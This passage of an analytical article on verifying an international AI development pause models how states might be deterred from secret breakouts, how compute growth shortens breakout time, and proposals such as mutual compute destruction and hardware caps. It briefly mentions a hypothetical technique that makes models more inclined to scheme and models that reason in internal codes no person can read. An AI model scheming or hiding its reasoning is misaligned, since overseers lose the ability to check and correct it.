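| Both advance (R) | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while the rival advances (S) | 0.6 |

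The payoffs combine the value of surviving, the value of controlling advanced AI, the cost of development and the risk of catastrophe. That risk is 10% if neither country advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Each country prefers a joint pause to a race, but without monitoring, each does better by cheating regardless of what the other does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose monitoring would uncover a secret project at an average rate of m discoveries per month. The project then escapes discovery throughout the window with probability e^(−mw). If the rival discovers it in time, the rival restarts and both countries race. Cheating is therefore worth e^(−mw)·T + (1 − e^(−mw))·R on average, and complying is worth C. Complying is at least as good when

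**m ≥ ξ/w**, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)].

Here ξ measures how tempting a breakout is, and in the example it is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. Because w is in the denominator, doubling the window halves the discovery rate needed for deterrence. With a 12-month window, the countries need 0.032 discoveries per month, which means a secret project would last 31 months on average before anyone found it. A 36-month window would need a third of that rate. So a longer breakout time reduces the monitoring needed to deter cheating and gives governments more time to react.

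Monitoring also reduces each country's payoff, in the example by 27m, where m is the rate of discoveries per month. Neither country will accept a reduction larger than the 1.5 it gains from pausing instead of racing, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.056. The window must therefore be at least 0.383/0.056, about 6.89 months. With a shorter window, enough monitoring to deter a breakout would reduce each country's payoff by more than it gains from the pause.

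| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Discoveries per month needed | Payoff from pausing, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would refuse to keep cooperating. The window passes the critical length after 18.9 months. Cooperation fails after 14.8 months if the leader needs one month to restart after a discovery, and after 10.9 months if it needs two.

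These dates are illustrative. Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and small changes in the inputs move the dates a long way:

- Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement going to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting.
- If computing power doubles every three months instead of six, cooperation fails after 10.9 months.
- If the follower expects to get only 45% of the control in a race, and not half, it has less to gain from pausing, and cooperation fails after 10.8 months.
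- If the countries also verify that the follower does as much safety research as the leader, the pause becomes safer and so more valuable to both. Cooperation then lasts to month 25.5.

The main example also assumes a weak follower, whose research runs only as fast as the leader's would with 1.7% of its computing power. A follower with as many chips as the leader would make up the six months in 4.4 months, and at these costs the two could never reach an agreement. In every variation, the window is shorter after two years than at the start.

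Deterrence in this game also depends on the leader being willing to restart. In the example, the leader gets a payoff of 1.0 if it restarts after discovering cheating and 0.6 if it waits, so the threat is credible. But if a race is dangerous enough, a government that has caught its rival cheating would rather wait than race. Gan runs the game with the risks of the underlying scenario, in which racing brings an 80% chance of catastrophe. The threat isn't credible for the first six months, until safety research has made a race more survivable, and the agreement then holds only until month 10.4.

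What counts as winning also matters. A follower who cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause overtakes the paused leader. But if the leader restarts on schedule, it is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists, in month 39.6. The game therefore applies only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. For anyone who wants to keep dangerous AI from existing at all, a breakout is a failure whoever is ahead, and the length of the window matters more than the race.

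### Deterring a breakout and stopping one

At the monitoring threshold, a breakout still succeeds 68% of the time, since the payoffs give e^(−ξ) = 1.5/2.2 = 0.68. The 32% chance of discovery is only just enough to deter a country, because it makes cheating no better than complying. A government would attempt a breakout if it valued control of AI slightly more than its rivals supposed, or if it wrongly believed it could hide its project, and it would probably succeed.

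To keep the chance that a breakout succeeds at or below β, the parties need a discovery rate of m ≥ ln(1/β)/w. For a 5% chance and a 12-month window, that is 0.25 discoveries per month, which is almost eight times the rate needed for deterrence and more than four times the highest rate the countries in the example would pay for. At that highest rate, a breakout would succeed about half the time.

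A longer breakout window provides assurance only if the parties don't cancel out the whole advantage by reducing monitoring. In the example, if they have a 36-month window and cut monitoring to the new threshold, a breakout again succeeds 68% of the time, compared with about 14% if they keep monitoring at the highest level the example allows.

The September 2026 proposal calls for assurance so that institutions have time to stop a violator who has decided to go ahead. Gan's threshold can't replace the 95% rule for choosing a target, and an agreement that meets the threshold may still leave the true breakout time below the floor.

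### What happens to a three-year target

Gan also considers two countries that are equal in both capability and computing power. Neither has a lead to erase, so a breakout counts as decisive once the violator has advanced a certain distance. Let Δ be the months a full-speed secret project would need to cover that distance if it began on the first day of the pause. If it begins d months into the pause, it needs

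τ(d) = (1/γ)·ln[1 + (e^(γΔ) − 1)·e^(−γd)],

where γ is the monthly growth rate of research capacity, ln 2/12 if capacity doubles every year.

Gan uses this equation for distances of up to 18 months. If the distance runs from the permitted frontier to dangerous AI, τ is the breakout time, so the equation can also show what would happen to a multi-year target. The following figures come from applying the equation this way and are not results from the paper.

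| Breakout time at the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 7.0 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 24 months | 15.9 | 9.7 | 5.5 |
| 36 months | 26.0 | 17.5 | 10.9 |
| 58 months | 47 | 36 | 26 |

A three-year breakout time halves in two years and falls below the one-year floor after about 34 months. A violator who starts on the first day finishes in month 36, and one who waits two years finishes in month 41½. The two-year wait delays the finish by less than six months, mostly because the stock of chips is larger by then.

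The pessimistic case gets worse faster. With an error factor of three, a three-year target leaves a one-in-twenty chance that the true breakout time starts below one year. After two years of growth, a true breakout time of one year would have shrunk to less than four months, and the original margin would be too small to allow for the designers' errors.

The breakout time at the start of a pause must roughly equal the breakout time the parties want at the end plus the length of the pause. To have 36 months of breakout time left after two years, they would need about 58 months at the start. For a three-year pause they would need 70 months, and for a five-year pause 94 months, or nearly eight years. Few combinations of deleting models and confiscating chips could make breakout take that long.

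A longer target breakout time makes deterrence last longer. At Gan's monitoring costs, and assuming the pause has no fixed end, two equal countries could sustain an agreement for about 12 months with a one-year breakout time, about 31 months with two years, and about 46 months with three.

Assurance still declines in the meantime. At Parshall's rate of about one discovery every eight months, a violator with a 36-month breakout time would escape the inspectors about 1% of the time. Once the breakout time has fallen to 17.5 months, that rises to 11%. Neither figure allows any time for governments to decide and act.

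If computing power is frozen, so that γ is zero, the breakout time after two years is the same as at the start. If the freeze also binds the violator, breakout takes longer, because the original three years assumed the violator would acquire more chips along the way. With only the computing power available on the first day, the same research would take about ten years. Designers could count on those ten years for a covert project that can't obtain new chips, but not for a state that quits openly and reopens its chip factories.

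Better algorithms would keep shortening breakout time even if the chip stock were frozen, which is one reason Astral Codex Ten gives for not letting Plan A run for many decades. A freeze on chips therefore only delays the problem, though for much longer than a pause in which the stock quadruples every year.

### Plan A's growing stock of chips

Plan A would deliberately let the stock of chips grow, since the projects it allows improve mainly by adding chips. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, an essay from Forethought, argues that this growth makes any later breakdown of the deal much more dangerous.

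The essay uses the plan's figures for the world's computing power, which grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033 and more slowly afterwards. That makes it about 100 times larger by 2033 and 10,000 times larger by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion run about five times faster. At that rate, an intelligence explosion would run about 25 times faster with the computing power of 2033 and 625 times faster with that of 2040, which the essay rounds to 600. The table also shows the result of the square-root rule that Gan uses.

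| If the deal fails in | Computing power compared with 2030 | Speed-up, Forethought's figures | Speed-up, square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | 10 times |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | about 600 times | 100 times |

On Forethought's figures, an explosion that would have taken a year takes two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that some steps take a fixed time however many chips a project has. If researchers have to wait a week to learn whether an attempt worked, more computing power doesn't shorten the wait. To compress a year into a day, a project would have to get around nearly every such wait, with no time to check that its shortcuts worked. This objection is a good reason to doubt the factor of 600, but it does little to help the plan, because even a factor of ten would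 cut a three-year breakout time to less than four months.

During a pause, algorithmic advances accumulate along with chips. Under Plan A, companies publish their algorithms, and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. A state that left the deal could immediately use all the banned methods. The number of companies and countries with enough chips for a dangerous breakout also rises through the 2030s, and each has a reason to break out first if it suspects that another is about to.

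How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the deal. If an ordinary intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone, a failed deal that makes it faster does little additional harm. The essay's concern matters most if a shortage of computing power would otherwise have prevented an explosion, because the plan would then create the danger.

### Destroying the chips if the deal fails

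Plan A addresses this through "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and its chips would stop working without regular encrypted messages from China. China's data centres would be in Canada, with the roles reversed. If either side broke the deal, the other would withhold the messages and destroy the sites. Each country would keep a reserve of chips matching its holdings before the deal, so that both could return to roughly their old positions. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists reversibility as one of the plan's four principles.

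In theory, this restores the lost breakout time, because a violator would lose the new chips before it could use them much. Forethought's essay raises three doubts.

Detection would have to be extremely quick. If it takes several days, the intelligence explosion may already be over, or the violator may have copied its models and methods elsewhere before its data centres are disabled. A violator could also use millions of expert-level AIs to find flaws in the monitoring system.

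Destruction would also have to be quick, and a violator would prepare for it by disabling the shutdown mechanism in its chips and flying in troops to defend the sites. The arrangement gets harder with more than two powers. If Europe caught up and placed some data centres near the United States and others near China, the United States and China could each destroy only some of Europe's chips and would depend on each other to destroy the rest.

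The essay's most serious doubt is whether the victim of cheating would be willing to carry out its threat. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps a country from attacking. Here the same fear would discourage the victim from following through, because if it destroyed the violator's data centres, it would lose its own. It would also have to destroy chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

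China would have a further reason to hesitate before punishing an American violation. Under the plan, the United States has 35% of the world's computing power in 2040 and China has 20%. If both fell back on their reserves, the United States would have 80% and China 8%, so China would go from having a little over half as much computing power as its rival to having a tenth as much.

Gan's model depends on a different threat, which is to restart development. Fear of AI makes this threat less credible and the threat to destroy the violator's chips more credible. A government that thinks a race would probably be fatal has little reason to restart and strong reason to destroy the chips, while one that has stopped worrying would restart readily but be reluctant to sacrifice its economy. Parties can't rely on either threat alone if they don't know how much their successors will fear AI.

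The essay suggests programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres when they detect a violation, instead of leaving the decision to people. That would prevent hesitation, but a false alarm would destroy much of the world economy, and Gan's model doesn't include false alarms. A reader replying to Forethought thinks good enough verification would solve most of the difficulties, and asks whether slowing chip production might also be sensible. Slower production would help with all three doubts, because governments would have more time and less to destroy.

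### Capping hardware instead

Forethought leans towards the reverse of Plan A. Governments would ban new data centres and chip factories, and let AI improve slowly through better software. If such a deal collapsed, there would be no huge stock of new chips to speed up the race.

The essay describes two drawbacks of improving AI through better software rather than more chips. First, it is probably less safe. With more chips, developers can run large models that reason in readable text, whereas software gains may lead them to use smaller models that reason in internal codes no person can read. Second, better software is more likely than chips to reach covert projects. Companies could reduce this leakage by tightening security and favouring methods that work only at large scale or only on their own hardware.

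The main argument for starting with a hardware cap is that it is easier to reverse than a buildup. Governments can build more computing power later if they find they need it to keep AI safe. But if they build first and then find that they can't reliably detect violations, they would have to destroy enormously valuable property, which few would agree to do. The same Forethought reader replies that software is harder to govern than hardware and much less predictable, because someone might discover a method of learning that needs far less data.

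Readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed going further. One suggestion was to let algorithms advance but restrict the supply of chips so heavily that progress slows for 15 to 30 years. Another was to destroy many existing chips, the factories and the machines that equip them, so that rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years. The plan's proponents replied that dismantling the supply chain might be as good as Plan A or better, but they worried about covert projects. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips gives little advantage in a world full of data centres, but could be decisive in a world without them, especially if the project improved its algorithms during long negotiations over restarting AI.

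The reader who made the second suggestion answered that chips wear out after about five years, so a covert project without new supplies would shrink. A country that began building large numbers of robots or weapons would also stand out if nobody else had advanced AI. This answer is persuasive about a project's size but less so about its algorithms, which don't wear out.

A strict pause avoids much of this dispute because it doesn't require either chips or software to improve. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, for example, doesn't require Plan A's build-up. A cap on total computing power is close to essential for a pause with a target breakout time. The cap should not be on the number of chips, since computing power could then grow unnoticed as better chips replaced old ones.

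### Tightening the limit during a pause

A cap on computing power deals with the decline in breakout time that designers can foresee. The September proposal relies on adjustable limits to handle surprises. In its example, the pause permits models up to Model 8, which is 20% more capable than Model 7, and the best open-weight model is only as good as Model 5. Someone then leaks a method that makes algorithms 20% more efficient. The authority in charge should strongly consider ordering the destruction of Model 8 and moving the limit back to Model 7.

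The proposal describes this as a toy example, because efficiency and capability aren't the same thing. A 20% gain in efficiency affects breakout time as much as 20% more chips would. Under the square-root rule, it would speed up research by about 10% and shorten a three-year breakout time by three months. Withdrawing one model might offset that, and cutting everyone's computing power by a sixth would also offset it.

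A large leak, however, would greatly shorten breakout time. The transformer cut the computation needed about sevenfold, and a second advance of that size would reduce a breakout time of three years to less than 14 months. The parties would then have to give up six-sevenths of their chips to get back to three years. Deleting models wouldn't work, since violators can always use the best open-weight one.

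It is doubtful that governments would accept any tightening. Another story from the discussion below the AI Futures Project's announcement describes how it could go wrong. An Indian company publishes a paper about a training dataset that makes its model more pleasant to use, apparently with the approval of a lenient national regulator. Academics suspect that the dataset has also made the model smarter, though standard tests don't show it, and the paper is too vague for them to fully reconstruct what the company did. The American regulator has 200 staff and many other complaints to handle. By the time it raises the matter with India, European and American companies have copied the technique. Months later, tests suggest that the technique makes models more inclined to scheme, and a busy president has to persuade other leaders to withdraw it when everyone already uses it.

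The story is invented, but its obstacles are realistic, since the evidence is ambiguous and arrives late, and users would notice the loss. It concerns Plan A, under which models keep improving, and a new technique would stand out more in a full pause. The reader who wrote it doubts that governments could slow algorithmic progress by more than half in this way, and trusts them much more to control physical things such as chips and factories. The reader on Forethought's site makes a similar point, asking how the US and China would agree on which research is acceptable, and whether the louder president would win.

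Tightening the limit can also weaken the agreement it is meant to protect. In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 from the pause. If a stricter limit lowers that to 2.3 and leaves the other payoffs unchanged, cheating becomes more tempting, both countries will spend less on monitoring, and the shortest workable window rises from 6.9 months to 10.9. If the window was only just long enough before, the stricter limit has to lengthen it by four months to keep either country from doing better by leaving, and deleting a single model may not add that much.

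The parties could reduce the problem by agreeing on adjustments before they know whom these will hurt. Under the Iran deal's snapback, sanctions returned by default once someone had triggered it. An AI agreement could likewise cut the permitted computing power by a fixed share each year unless all parties confirmed that the estimated breakout time still met the target. A government that wanted to keep its chips would then need the others' consent. Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, an emergency tightening of the limit lapses after 30 days unless both powers approve it. An annual default would suit gradual erosion better than a sudden leak of a new method, because someone would still have to judge how much the method had changed the breakout time.
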